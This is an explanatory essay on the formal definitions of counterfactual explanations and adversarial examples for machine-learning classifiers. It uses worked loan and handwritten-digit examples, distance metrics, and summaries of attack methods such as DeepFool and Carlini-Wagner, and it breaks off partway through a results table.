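# Alternatives, adversarial examples and counterfactuals: the formal definitions and how they differ

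## Classifiers, distances and true labels

A classifier is a function that gives every input a label. A spam filter labels emails as spam or not spam, and a bank's scoring system labels loan applications as approved or rejected. When the input changes, the label may change. Researchers who want to explain a decision look for a *counterfactual*, roughly the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Researchers in computer security look for an *adversarial example*, roughly a slightly altered input that the classifier gets wrong. The same search procedure can find either, and since at least 2017 people have disagreed about whether these are two kinds of object or one kind with two names.

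Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, defined terms for stating that disagreement exactly. These terms require a classifier, a measure of distance between inputs, and a correct label for at least some inputs. Two settings from the same paper serve as examples.

### A loan and a digit

In the first setting, a woman applies for a loan through a bank's website. She enters her age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets, and an automated system rejects her application. An explanation of the decision might be that the system would have accepted her if her salary were €5,000 a year higher and she had one fewer open loan. She could act on that or use it to contest the rejection. An attack might be to claim two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. The system would then approve her even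 though her circumstances haven't changed.

In the second, a postal service uses a classifier to read handwritten digits from small grey images, and pays the sender €5 whenever a parcel goes to the wrong address. To explain why the classifier labels an image 6, an engineer finds a very similar image that it labels 5, and sees that the stroke at the lower left makes the difference. This is reassuring, since people tell the two digits apart in much the same way. An attacker who wants the €5 looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong, such as a 0 with a few stray dots around it that the classifier labels 5.

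### The classifier and its boundaries

A classifier is a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of all possible inputs, Y is the set of labels, and f(x) is the label that input x receives. To find f, a learning procedure searches a large family of functions for one that makes few errors on a set of labelled examples. Engineers then test that function on examples they held back. The definitions concern the trained function.

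Each input is a vector, which is a list of numbers. For a loan application, the numbers are salary, age and so on. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) represent an image by the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a vector of 784 numbers. A neural network classifier usually computes a score for each label. The scores are never negative and add up to 1, and f(x) is the label with the highest score.

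All the inputs that receive the same label make up a decision region, and the border between regions with different labels is a decision boundary. Freiesleben illustrates this with a loan classifier that uses only two features, salary and number of pets, so each applicant can be drawn as a point on paper and the boundary as a line. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 is just on the rejected side. She can reach the line by earning €1,000 more or by buying two more pets. One rule that fits both facts is "approve if the salary in thousands plus half the number of pets is at least 29.5". She starts at 28.5, and either change brings her to 29.5. The same definitions apply with 784 features, although the boundary can no longer be drawn.

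### Four distances

To speak of a small change, one needs a distance d(x, x') between inputs. Freiesleben asks little of it: it must never be negative, it must be zero only when the two inputs are identical, and it must come out the same in both directions. Many measures qualify. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines the four that come up most often:

- L0 counts the entries that differ.
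- L1, or Manhattan distance, adds up the sizes of the differences.
- L2, or Euclidean distance, is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences, add them, take the square root.
- L∞ is the largest single difference.

The L1 and L2 distances are given by ‖x − x'‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − x'ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p = 1 and p = 2. The L∞ distance is the limit of this formula as p goes to infinity.

Suppose x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) is an image of four pixels and x' = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) is an altered version. Their pixels differ by 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0. A second altered version, x'' = (0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6), differs from x by 0.2 in every pixel.

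| Distance | From x to x' | From x to x'' |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| L2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.04) = 0.4 |
| L∞ | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The input x' is nearer to the original under L0 and L1, but x'' is nearer under L2 and L∞. So "the nearest input with a different label" is undefined until we choose a distance, and the choice can change which input is nearest.

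The nearest counterfactual also depends on the units of each feature. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the profile nearest to each student's for which the network would predict an average grade. For one student, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain L2 distance gave a profile with a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. American grade averages normally stop at about 4. Exam scores range much more widely than grade averages, but plain L2 counts a point of either equally, so the search changed the grade average far more than was realistic. Scaling each feature by its spread in the data changed the result to 2.9 and 34.1, which a real student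 could have.

For explanations, Wachter and colleagues recommend L1, with each feature scaled in a similar way. Minimising L1 tends to leave most features unchanged, and people find an explanation that changes two features easier to follow than one that changes every feature a little. Attack researchers have mostly used L0, L2 and L∞ as rough stand-ins for what the human eye notices. For example, a handwritten 7 shifted one pixel to the left looks the same to a person, though many of its 784 pixel values have changed. Carlini and Wagner accept that no distance captures perceived similarity perfectly and decline to say which is best.

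### The true label and who decides it

The true label y(x) is the label that an input should receive, whatever the classifier predicts. Freiesleben describes it as the objectively correct label and adds that it often comes from expert judgement. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object to the word "objective". They argue that people construct every such set of labels by choosing which instrument to use, which experts or crowd workers to ask, and which categories to allow.

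A standard dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous using a field guide. The dataset's compiler put mushrooms of "unknown edibility" in with the poisonous ones and kept no record of which they were, so a classifier that labels one of them edible is marked wrong against a label that nobody checked. Researchers also trained a classifier to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. They relabelled the same pixels with 5 coarser types, trained again and got 92%. Confusing two fine types that belong to the same coarse type counts as an error only under the first labelling.

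The true label is still useful for definitions, but it is relative, because somebody has to decide how to assign labels before anyone can say that a classifier has made a mistake. Freiesleben seems to accept this when he describes misclassification as a mistake relative to the labels human experts would assign.

Experts also disagree, for reasons that Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate by borrowing a model from survey research. They write the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t as

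Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the item's true label and the other terms are sources of error. The first, βⱼ, belongs to the item: in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", the grammar leaves open which of the two can talk. The second, ρᵢ, belongs to the person, as when someone without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D as false every time it comes up. The last, σᵢⱼₜ, is a momentary slip, and the same person may get the same item right the next day.

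This model assumes that each input has one true label, which people can get wrong. That assumption seems mistaken for some tasks. Whether a sentence counts as hate speech, for example, may have no single answer, and Chew and colleagues offer a second version of the model in which each person has their own true label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. It cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. According to Freiesleben, an input may have no true label when even experts dispute the right answer.

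### Outputs without a right answer

Other inputs lack a true label because the set X contains every list of numbers of the right length, and most such lists describe nothing. Freiesleben distinguishes meaningless inputs, such as an applicant with a negative number of pets, from unrealistic ones, such as an applicant with five million pets. An input that is merely new differs from both because it can still have a true label. For example, an applicant with four pets and €29,000 may be missing from the training data, but she could apply tomorrow, and there would be a right way to treat her.

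The classifier labels every input, including those that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, until it got 1.69% of the test images wrong. On images of random pixels, its top score averaged 91%, which looks like near certainty that the image is a particular digit. The average was 92% on images of typeface characters and 87% on shrunken grey photographs. The scores for the ten digits must add up to 1 and there is no option for "not a digit", so some digit always scores highest, and nothing in ordinary training pushes the scores for random pixels towards an even split.

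Networks do not have to work this way. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) found the same pattern in an ordinary digit network, with a score above 0.5 for most noise images, and then trained a modified network that made no prediction for almost all of them. But the usual definitions assume a function that labels everything, so f is defined on all of X and y on only part of it. If the classifier labels a square of static "5", it has not made a mistake in the sense the definitions require, because static has no true label.

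Almost anyone can supply the true label of a digit, but the label that a loan application should receive is less clear. It could be an experienced loan officer's decision, or whatever the applicant's later repayments would have justified, and a bank never observes the repayments of someone it turned away.

### Where the two traditions come from

Many papers date the study of attacks on classifiers to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention by showing that changes too small to see could fool image classifiers. Biggio and Roli (2017) complain about this in *Wild Patterns* and trace the field to spam filtering in 2004. Spammers were misspelling words that filters had learned to associate with spam and adding harmless words to their messages. Security researchers call this *evasion*, an attack that changes only the input to the trained classifier and leaves the training data alone.

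*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between spammer and filter as a game in which every change to an email has a cost. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message labelled innocent. The paper describes the result as the "nearest instance (costwise)" with that label, so the security literature had the idea of a nearest input on the other side of a boundary from early on. The spammer also has a reason to limit the changes, because an email altered so heavily that it no longer sells anything is not worth sending. *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, soon dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly and showed how to learn enough about a linear filter to attack it.

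Counterfactuals come from philosophy. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is about something that did not happen, and it is not obvious what could make it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactuals* (2019), the most popular answer among philosophers is that the sentence is true if the match lights in the closest possible worlds in which I strike it. This answer goes back mainly to Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973, though William Todd had stated a version in 1964. Lewis took the closest worlds to be those most similar to ours. Worlds without oxygen are too far away to count against the sentence.

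Wachter and colleagues applied this to machine learning in 2017, in a paper about what people judged by an algorithm are owed under European data protection law. They replaced possible worlds with input vectors, and closeness with a distance of the kind described above. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without anyone having to examine the model's internals. Martens and Provost had earlier looked for words to delete from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult", but their method could only remove words from documents. Wachter and colleagues suggested handling numerical inputs in general with optimisation techniques that researchers had already developed for adversarial attacks.

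## The definitions, from alternative to adversarial example

The same search can find either a counterfactual or an adversarial example, so Freiesleben defines both by their properties rather than by how they are found.

### From alternative to adversarial

An input x' is an *alternative* to the original input x if the classifier gives the two different labels:

f(x') ≠ f(x)

This is a weak condition. If the classifier labels an image 6, every image it labels differently is an alternative, however little the two images have in common.

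An *ε-alternative* is an alternative near the original. Somebody picks a number ε greater than zero, and x' must satisfy

d(x', x) < ε and f(x') ≠ f(x)

The definition can be pictured as a step from x that crosses a decision boundary and lands less than ε away. The inequality is strict, so an input at a distance of exactly ε does not count.

A *counterfactual* is an alternative at the smallest possible distance:

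d(x', x) is minimal subject to f(x') ≠ f(x)

A counterfactual is the closest point to the input on the other side of a boundary. The formula has no ε to limit the distance, so the nearest alternative is a counterfactual even if it is far away. If several alternatives tie for nearest, each is a counterfactual.

So far only the classifier's outputs have mattered. The next definition brings in the true label. An input x' is *misclassified* if

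f(x') ≠ y(x')

The original x does not appear here. An expert could discover that x' is misclassified without knowing that anyone had altered anything.

Finally, x' is an *adversarial* to x if it is a misclassified ε-alternative. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, write this out as three conditions, which makes it easy to check:

1. x' is close to x: d(x', x) < ε.
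2. The output has changed: f(x') ≠ f(x).
3. The new output is wrong: f(x') ≠ y(x').

A counterfactual must be the nearest alternative, whether or not its label is right, while an adversarial example only needs to be near enough but must have the wrong label. Freiesleben argues for both differences and thinks misclassification is the more important one. He also gives a definition for searches that aim at one chosen output, such as approval on premium terms.

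### A worked example

Suppose a bank looks at two features, savings s (in thousands of euros) and number of pets p. It accepts an applicant when

s + 2p ≥ 10

An applicant is truly creditworthy when s ≥ 9, regardless of pets. Freiesleben takes the example of using pets to get a loan from *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019). He also suggests how a classifier could learn to count pets in an applicant's favour. Pets are expensive, so in a bank's past records the people who own them may tend to have more money. Or perhaps people with pets often have children too, and are more reliable for that reason. Either way, the records would link pets with repayment, even though buying a pet doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

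Our applicant has €6,000 and one pet, so x = (6, 1). Her score is 6 + 2 = 8 and the bank rejects her. That is the right decision, because her savings are below €9,000. We set ε to 4.5 and measure distance with L1, so €1,000 counts as much as one pet.

| Input (s, p) | Score | Bank's decision | Truly creditworthy | Distance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 8 | reject | no | 0 | the original |
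| (6, 2) | 10 | accept | no | 1 | counterfactual and adversarial |
| (8, 1) | 10 | accept | no | 2 | adversarial only |
| (9, 1) | 11 | accept | yes | 3 | correctly classified ε-alternative |
| (9, 0) | 9 | reject | yes | 4 | misclassified, but not an alternative |
| (10, 2) | 14 | accept | yes | 5 | alternative outside ε |

She is two points short. She could gain them with one more pet, a distance of 1, or with €2,000 more in savings, a distance of 2. No combination of pets and savings is shorter than adding one pet, so (6, 2) is the only counterfactual. It is also adversarial, because the bank would be lending to someone with €6,000.

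The input (8, 1) is adversarial for the same reason, but it isn't a counterfactual, because (6, 2) is nearer. So some adversarials are not counterfactuals, although *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) summarises Freiesleben's result by describing adversarials as the misclassified counterfactuals. Freiesleben's closing discussion encourages that reading by calling them "special cases of (more distal) misclassified counterfactuals", even though by his definition all counterfactuals for an input are equally close to it. The summary does fit Leemann and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require the nearest input. They call any ε-alternative a *recourse*, meaning a change that could get someone a better decision, so every adversarial is a recourse.

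At (9, 0) the bank wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant. But it also rejected the original, so the change did not affect the output and the second condition fails.

An applicant with €6,000 and six pets would score 18, and the bank would wrongly accept her. The point (6, 6) fails to be an adversarial example only because its distance, 5, is too large.

### Changing ε, the allowed changes and the bank's rule

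The same five inputs fall into different categories if we alter one part of the set-up at a time.

| Input | With ε = 1.5 | With pets fixed at one | With the bank's rule changed to s ≥ 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | counterfactual and adversarial | not allowed | not an alternative |
| (8, 1) | alternative outside ε | counterfactual and adversarial | not an alternative |
| (9, 1) | alternative outside ε | correctly classified ε-alternative | counterfactual, correctly classified |
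| (9, 0) | misclassified, but not an alternative | not allowed | correctly classified ε-alternative |
| (10, 2) | alternative outside ε | not allowed | alternative outside ε |

Shrinking ε removes adversarials but doesn't change the counterfactual. At ε = 1 no adversarials remain, because (6, 2) is at a distance of exactly 1. Raising ε to 5.5 brings two more points within range: (10, 2), which the bank gets right, and (6, 6), which it gets wrong.

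The middle column needs a way to rule out changes. In *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024) use an *actionable set*, all the changed versions of x that are feasible in the real world. In their loan example, an applicant can ask for a smaller loan or a different repayment period but cannot change her age or credit score. If our applicant's actionable set contains only inputs with one pet, the nearest accepted input in that set is (8, 1).

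Even when we ban the irrelevant change, (8, 1) is still misclassified and so still adversarial. The bank gives her two points for the pet she already has, so it accepts her at €8,000, when she should need €9,000. To get a counterfactual that the bank classifies correctly, we would have to stop the bank from counting pets, and restricting what she may change does not do that.

Freiesleben's definitions contain no actionable set, but the distance can be chosen to have the same effect. Leemann and colleagues point out that banning a change amounts to giving it an infinite distance. In this example, a much smaller penalty is enough. If one pet counts for more than €2,000, (8, 1) is nearer than (6, 2), and at exactly €2,000 the two tie.

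Ballet and colleagues shift the weights in the opposite direction. Their attacker wants to avoid the features that an expert would check, so they give changes to important features more weight in the distance and changes to unimportant ones less. With pets at a tenth of their former weight, (6, 2) would be at a distance of 0.1. Such an attack searches for the nearest input with the desired output. If it finds that input, it has found a counterfactual in Freiesleben's sense, measured by a distance that suits the attacker.

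In the last column, the bank's rule always gives the correct label, so there are no adversarial examples, however large ε is. The applicant still has a counterfactual, (9, 1), which she would reach by saving another €3,000. Leemann and colleagues observe about recourse in general that every change that alters the model's decision also alters the correct decision if f and y agree everywhere.

### Vectors, explanations and examples

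Freiesleben uses "counterfactual" and "adversarial" as nouns for vectors, and "explanation" and "example" for presentations of those vectors. A *counterfactual explanation* presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand. An *adversarial example* depicts an adversarial, but doesn't have to be understandable. Most other authors call the vector itself an adversarial example.

He also defines a *contrastive explanation*, which presents an alternative in contrast to the original so that a person can understand it. The alternative need not be the nearest. An engineer who shows a colleague the nearest image that the classifier labels 5, without showing the 6 she started from, has given a counterfactual explanation but not a contrastive one.

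For tables of named features, he turns a vector into a sentence by subtracting the original input from the new one, dropping the zero entries and reading out the rest. For the counterfactual this gives (6, 2) − (6, 1) = (0, 1), or "If you had one more pet, the bank would have accepted you." For (9, 1) it gives (3, 0), or "If you had €3,000 more in savings, the bank would have accepted you." Both sentences are true and are contrastive explanations, but only the one about the pet is a counterfactual explanation. This method doesn't work for images, because "pixel 412 would be 0.3 brighter" means nothing to a person, but one can show the image instead, just as one can play a sound.

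Ties can leave several equally good explanations. If one pet counts for exactly €2,000, "one more pet" and "€2,000 more in savings" explain the same rejection equally well. Freiesleben follows earlier usage in calling this the Rashomon effect, and notes that the explanations may be incompatible. Some researchers would present several of them, while others would select one, for instance by its relevance to the user. Freiesleben considers the question open. An attacker doesn't have to choose between ties, because any adversarial example that works is enough.

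*Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU, gives the popular sentence "If you had two more pets, your loan application would have been granted" as an example of both. Under the strict vocabulary, both labels depend on conditions. Take the applicant from the earlier salary example, who could get her loan by earning €1,000 more or by buying two pets. With L1 and salaries in thousands, the raise is at a distance of 1 and the pets are at a distance of 2, so the raise is the nearest alternative and the sentence about pets is only a contrastive explanation. It becomes a counterfactual explanation if the distance counts a pet as €500 or less. It describes an adversarial example only if she would be a bad risk with three pets and the same salary, and if ε is large enough to allow the change.

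### With two labels, an adversarial keeps its true label

In the first table, the two adversarials have the same true label as the original, and the correctly classified ε-alternative has a different one. This holds whenever there are only two labels and the classifier labels the original correctly.

Suppose x' is an ε-alternative to x, both inputs have true labels, and f(x) = y(x). The claim is that x' is adversarial exactly when y(x') = y(x).

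Suppose first that the true label has not changed, so y(x') = y(x). The classifier classifies x correctly, so f(x) = y(x) = y(x'). But x' is an alternative, so f(x') ≠ f(x). Therefore f(x') ≠ y(x'), so x' is misclassified and hence adversarial.

Now suppose that x' is adversarial. Then f(x') differs from y(x'), because x' is misclassified, and it also differs from f(x), because x' is an alternative. With only two labels, just one label differs from f(x'), so y(x') and f(x) must be the same label. Since f(x) = y(x), we get y(x') = y(x). ∎

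The first half of the proof holds for any number of labels, but the second half depends on the number and fails with ten digits. Suppose the classifier labels a 3 correctly, and someone alters the image until people read it as an 8 and the classifier labels it 9. The true label has changed, but the output is still wrong. So with many labels, if the classifier got the original right, an ε-alternative that keeps its true label is always adversarial, but an adversarial ε-alternative need not keep its true label.

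Leemann and colleagues rely on the two-label version, though they don't state it as a theorem. In their setting, a model advises a bank and a panel of human experts makes the final decision, so advice to an applicant is of little use unless it would also convince the panel. They treat the panel's verdict as the true label and define *non-adversarial recourse* as an ε-alternative that the model classifies correctly. They say these are exactly the changes that also flip the panel's verdict, which is right with two labels whenever the model and the panel agreed about the original application.

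### When the original is already misclassified

Freiesleben's definitions don't require f(x) = y(x). He says only that x is usually real data, which classifiers sometimes misclassify.

The original here is (9, 0), the creditworthy applicant whom the bank rejects. If we allow only whole numbers of pets, she has two counterfactuals at a distance of 1, (10, 0) and (9, 1). The bank correctly accepts both. Her true label has not changed, but neither input is adversarial, because each change corrects the bank's mistake.

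She also has adversarial examples, such as (8, 1), at a distance of 2, where she would have €1,000 less and one more pet. The bank would now accept her, but she would no longer be creditworthy. The true label has changed and the input is adversarial, which is the reverse of the theorem.

The reversal holds whenever there are two labels and the original is misclassified. Any alternative then receives the label that the original should have had, so it is misclassified exactly when the true label has changed. For a wrongly rejected applicant, Leemann and colleagues' two descriptions of good advice therefore no longer agree. Non-adversarial recourse leaves the experts' verdict unchanged, which is what she wants, because the experts already judged that she should be accepted.

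Freiesleben's definition doesn't require f(x) = y(x). It seems odd to call (8, 1) an attack on a bank that was already wrong about this applicant, and readers who agree can add f(x) = y(x) as a fourth condition.

### Who chooses ε

Freiesleben lets the attacker choose ε. If ε is too small, there may be no adversarials, and if it is very large, inputs that look nothing like the original can qualify. Strictly speaking, an input is therefore adversarial only relative to a particular x and ε, and calling it "adversarial" without specifying both is shorthand.

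As ε grows, whether an input counts as adversarial depends more on the third condition. In the limit, every input the classifier gets wrong is adversarial to every original with a different output. If ε were large enough, an ordinary mistake on a badly written 5 would count as an adversarial to a tidy 0, though nobody had altered anything. The definitions don't mention an attacker's intention or an act of alteration, so only ε separates adversarials from everyday errors, and the definitions include no rule for setting it.

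Altmeyer and colleagues rely on ε even more heavily. They train classifiers on counterfactuals to make later explanations more realistic, and they want adversarial examples as a by-product. Their search moves an input step by step towards another label. From each search they keep the most altered version in which every feature has moved by less than ε, and treat it as an adversarial example. They note that this departs from Freiesleben, who distinguishes adversarial examples by misclassification. They prefer an older idea of an attack as a change too small to notice.

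A test based only on the size of the change would classify the inputs in the loan table differently. It would count (9, 1) as adversarial, although the bank is right to accept it. It would also count (7, 1), which scores 9 and is still rejected, because the test does not require the output to change. This may do little harm in training if ε is very small. But the test defines a different set of inputs, so results about "adversarial examples" in one sense need not hold in the other.

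### Inputs without a true label

As Freiesleben notes, an input that has no true label cannot be misclassified, so it cannot be adversarial. Counterfactuals do not need a true label, because their definition compares only outputs.

This case comes up easily in the loan example. If we now let X contain every pair of numbers, as input spaces usually do, the nearest alternative for the applicant at (9, 0) is (9, ½), which has a score of exactly 10 and is at a distance of 0.5. No applicant has half a pet, so this input has no correct classification. It is a counterfactual and an ε-alternative. It isn't adversarial, but the bank hasn't classified it correctly either.

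Freiesleben's ε-alternatives therefore come in three kinds: those with the wrong label, those with the right label, and those for which no label is right. Leemann and colleagues assume that y assigns a label to every input in X, so in their framework every recourse is either adversarial or non-adversarial. This assumption is reasonable if a panel of experts could label any input, but the panel would presumably decline to label an application that gives the number of pets as 0.5.

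Ballet and colleagues handle the problem by requiring an altered input to be coherent. For instance, an age cannot be negative, and a yes-or-no feature must be either yes or no. Their experiments enforce this only partly, since they keep each feature within the range found in the data but treat whole-number features as continuous, which allows fractional values. They also count an attack as successful whenever the output changes, without checking the true label, so it is unclear how many of their successes are adversarial examples by Freiesleben's definition.

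A related difficulty is that a single true label may be too coarse. Friedbaum and colleagues replace y(x) with the true probability of each class, such as the chance that this applicant repays. Their definition of a trustworthy change has three parts:

- The cost of getting from x to x' is at most ε.
- The true probabilities at x' are within a tolerance δ of a chosen target, such as "repays with probability at least 0.8".
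- x' belongs to the actionable set.

These conditions do not include the output f(x'). One of their examples is a change that raises a cancer patient's chance of survival from 15% to 40%. A classifier that predicts the more likely outcome gives the same answer before and after the change, so the improved case is not even an alternative in Freiesleben's terms, though the patient would want to know about it.

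### The numbers on the form and the person behind it

Freiesleben attaches true labels to vectors, so an applicant can deceive the bank without submitting an adversarial example. Suppose our applicant, who has €6,000 and one pet, lies on the form. If she claims a second pet, she submits (6, 2), which is adversarial. If she claims to have €9,000, she submits (9, 1). The bank accepts, and someone with €9,000 is creditworthy, so the input is correctly classified and not adversarial. Yet both lies deceive the bank, and the one about her savings is more serious.

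Defining y as the right decision about the person who filled in the form would avoid this. Both lies would then lead to misclassification. But the same vector could have two true labels, depending on who sent it, so y would no longer be a function of the input.

Freiesleben deals with part of this gap by separating two levels. An explanation or attack operates at the *model level* if it describes changes to f's numerical inputs that change its output, and at the *real-world level* if it describes changes to the actual features, such as the money in the applicant's account, that change the actual outcome. Something that works at the model level may fail in the real world. An applicant may need five years to save the extra money, and by then the bank may reject her for her age or may have switched to another algorithm. An attacker who has found an image that fools the postal service's digit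 reader still has to print it, and the printer, lighting and camera will alter the pixels that the classifier receives.

Whether a counterfactual exists also depends on which inputs we allow. Freiesleben says that there is always one as long as there is any alternative. That is true when features move in fixed steps, as euros and cents do, but it can fail when they vary continuously. Suppose the bank accepts an applicant with exactly €10,000 and no pets, but would reject her with any smaller amount. If amounts vary continuously, every rejected input has another that is nearer to hers, so she has no counterfactual. If amounts are in whole cents, her counterfactual is €9,999.99.

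## Untargeted and targeted adversarial examples

The bank that counted pets could give only two answers, so changing its answer always meant getting the other one. A digit classifier can give ten, so an attacker may want any wrong digit or a particular one. Freiesleben's postal attacker earns €5 for every parcel that goes astray and so profits from any misread digit, which makes the attack untargeted. Someone who wants a neighbour's parcel to arrive at number 5 needs the classifier to read a 5, which makes the attack targeted.

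An *untargeted* adversarial example is an input near the original that receives any wrong label. A *targeted* one receives a particular wrong label t, which the attacker has chosen beforehand:

- untargeted: d(x', x) < ε and f(x') is wrong
- targeted: d(x', x) < ε and f(x') = t, where t ≠ y(x)

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the current official wording of NIST, the US standards agency. An attack is targeted if "the adversarial example's class is selected by the attacker", and untargeted if the examples are "misclassified to any other incorrect class". The glossary describes an adversarial example more loosely, as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior", with no requirement to stay close to the original. The introduction to evasion attacks mentions only changes to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice",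 which leaves out untargeted attacks.

For example, suppose a classifier labels a number A if it is below 3, B if it is at least 3 but below 5, and C if it is 5 or more. The original is x = 2, and we assume that the correct label for every number up to 10 is A, so B and C are both mistakes there. With ε = 2, the untargeted adversarial examples are the numbers from 3 to 4. The classifier labels them all B, so there are no targeted adversarial examples for C. With ε = 4, the numbers from 5 to 6 are also within ε of x, and these are targeted adversarial examples for C.

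### Wrong compared with what?

Authors write "f(x') is wrong" in two main ways. Some require f(x') ≠ f(x), so that the output has changed. Others require f(x') ≠ y, where y is the true label of the original. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, uses the second form, and so do Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. (Freiesleben's own test uses the true label of the altered input instead.)

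If the classifier labels the original correctly, then f(x) = y and the two conditions are identical. They differ when the classifier mislabels the original. Suppose now that the true label of 2 is B, so the classifier's answer, A, is wrong.

| x' | Output | f(x') ≠ f(x) | f(x') ≠ y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no change) | A | no | yes |
| 3 | B | yes | no |
| 5 | C | yes | yes |

Under the second condition the attacker succeeds by doing nothing. Under the first, correcting the classifier's mistake counts as an attack.

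Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change for 20% of inputs. For their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they therefore used only images that the network had classified correctly. They did not do this for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where their network's accuracy was 80%, so the average change they report there for the easiest attack presumably includes many zeros, which lower it.

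Jung and Szyller deliberately separate the two conditions. They gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, picking images that seemed to lie close to a decision boundary, and trained a network until it had learned most of the wrong labels. Then they searched for small changes that would restore the true label. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, they succeeded for 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the network had learned. An ordinary attack on correctly classified images succeeded for 36.82%. The images changed back to their true label meet the first condition but not the second. Jung and Szyller call them targeted adversarial examples, although their own definition requires the target to differ from the true label.

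### The smallest change that gives another label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example", and their formula was a targeted one. Given an image x with m pixel values and a chosen label l, they look for the smallest change r that produces l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The second condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. D(x, l) denotes the solution, which is the closest image to x that f classifies as l, chosen arbitrarily if several images tie. In the example on the line, D(2, C) = 5. The formula contains neither a true label nor a limit ε on the size of the change. Experiments showed that the changes needed were tiny. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel caused every digit in a sample to be misclassified, while random noise with a standard deviation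 of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%.

Solving this problem exactly is hard for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues replace the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss falls as the network's prediction moves towards l, and c is the weight on distance. If c is very large, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, while a very small c allows solutions far from the original. The nearest success therefore comes from the largest c that still produces l. The paper specifies the smallest c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead of the distance.

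DeepFool drops the chosen label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the smallest change that gives any other output:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

Apart from the name, this is the definition of a counterfactual under L2 distance. If every label k has a linear score sₖ(x) = wₖ · x + bₖ and the classifier picks the highest, the answer has a formula. Let a be the current label. Label k draws level with a at a distance of

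|sₖ(x) − sₐ(x)| / ‖wₖ − wₐ‖₂

DeepFool calculates this for every label except a and moves to the nearest of these boundaries. Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, takes a step, and repeats until the label changes. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool then increases the total change by 2% to cross it. The result may not be the nearest alternative, but on one digit network the changes were on average a fifth the size of those from a faster one-step method.

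The three labels on the line could come from the scores s_A = 0, s_B = x − 3 and s_C = 2x − 8, with ties going to the later letter. At x = 2 the scores are 0, −1 and −4, so the formula gives a distance of 1 for B and 4/2 = 2 for C. The smaller of these is the correct untargeted distance, since the nearest alternative is x = 3. But 2 is too small to be the targeted distance for C. At x = 4, C ties with A, but B scores higher than both, and no number below 5 gets the label C.

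Carlini and Wagner returned to chosen labels, in work published at a security conference in 2017. They write the problem much as Szegedy and colleagues did, but put the weight on the other term:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

Here δ is the change and g(x') is the amount by which the highest score among the other labels exceeds t's score, or zero if t's score is at least as high. They look for the smallest c that produces an input classified as t. They can also require t's score to exceed the others by a margin, which gives an input farther from the original but more likely to fool a second network. With a large enough margin, nearly all their altered digits fooled the second network.

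How hard a targeted attack is depends on the target, so they report three cases: the easiest wrong label, a wrong label chosen at random, and the hardest one. On the line, the distances from 2 would be 1 for the easiest, 3 for the hardest and 2 on average. Their attacks succeeded every time, with these average distances:

| Images and distance | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
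| MNIST digits, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
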